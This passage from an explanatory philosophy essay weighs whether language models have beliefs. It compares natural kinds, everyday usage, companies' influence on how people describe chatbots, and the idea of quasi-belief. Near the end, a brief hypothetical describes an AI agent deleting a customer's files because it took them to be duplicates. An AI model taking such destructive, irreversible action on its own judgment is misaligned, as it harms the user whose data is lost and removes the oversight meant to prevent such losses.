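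Fodor would say there is something to discover, because a machine either has the right inner states or it doesn't. But scientists might find more than one kind of state that we could reasonably call belief. Shevlin compares this to vision. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different types of cell, so a biologist can study either vertebrate vision or vision in general. Similarly, there may be a narrow kind of state that includes human quirks, such as discomfort at evidence against one's beliefs, and a wider kind that people share with some machines. Scientists could discover that both exist, but we would still have to decide which to call belief.

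Grzankowski and colleagues think that everyday usage should help us decide whether language models have beliefs. Botanists have concluded that kelp is not a plant, but ordinary use of the word still gives them a reason to apply it to all green plants and not to some smaller group. If people readily say that language models believe things, that is some reason to look for a kind that includes both people and models. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that evidence about the models could outweigh this reason.

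Schwitzgebel expects usage to shift in this direction. People who work with robots will want to say where a robot thinks the pills are, and are unlikely to keep adding "in a sense that has nothing to do with consciousness". If nobody can tell whether the robots have experiences, people may come to use the word "believe" for the pattern of behaviour alone, even if the robots feel nothing.

Posłajko asks whether usage should change in this way. One reason for caution is that companies influence how people talk about their products. Shevlin describes companion apps whose designers deliberately encourage users to respond to them as they would to people. He cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. If people attribute beliefs to machines because of how companies design the machines to talk,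 this usage is weaker evidence than Grzankowski and colleagues suggest.

But refusing to use the word "belief" would also cause problems. We often need to know whether an agent that gave a false report was lying, which depends on what it took to be true. Quasi-belief might be enough for this, although in everyday conversation people would probably soon drop the "quasi".

Posłajko himself proposes that we attribute beliefs only to show what reasons justified an action, which would make the choice matter more. If an agent deleted a customer's files, saying that it believed they were duplicates would help an engineer find the fault, but it would also present the agent as having had a reason for deleting them. The customer might prefer to hear the company's reasons for letting it delete files at all.
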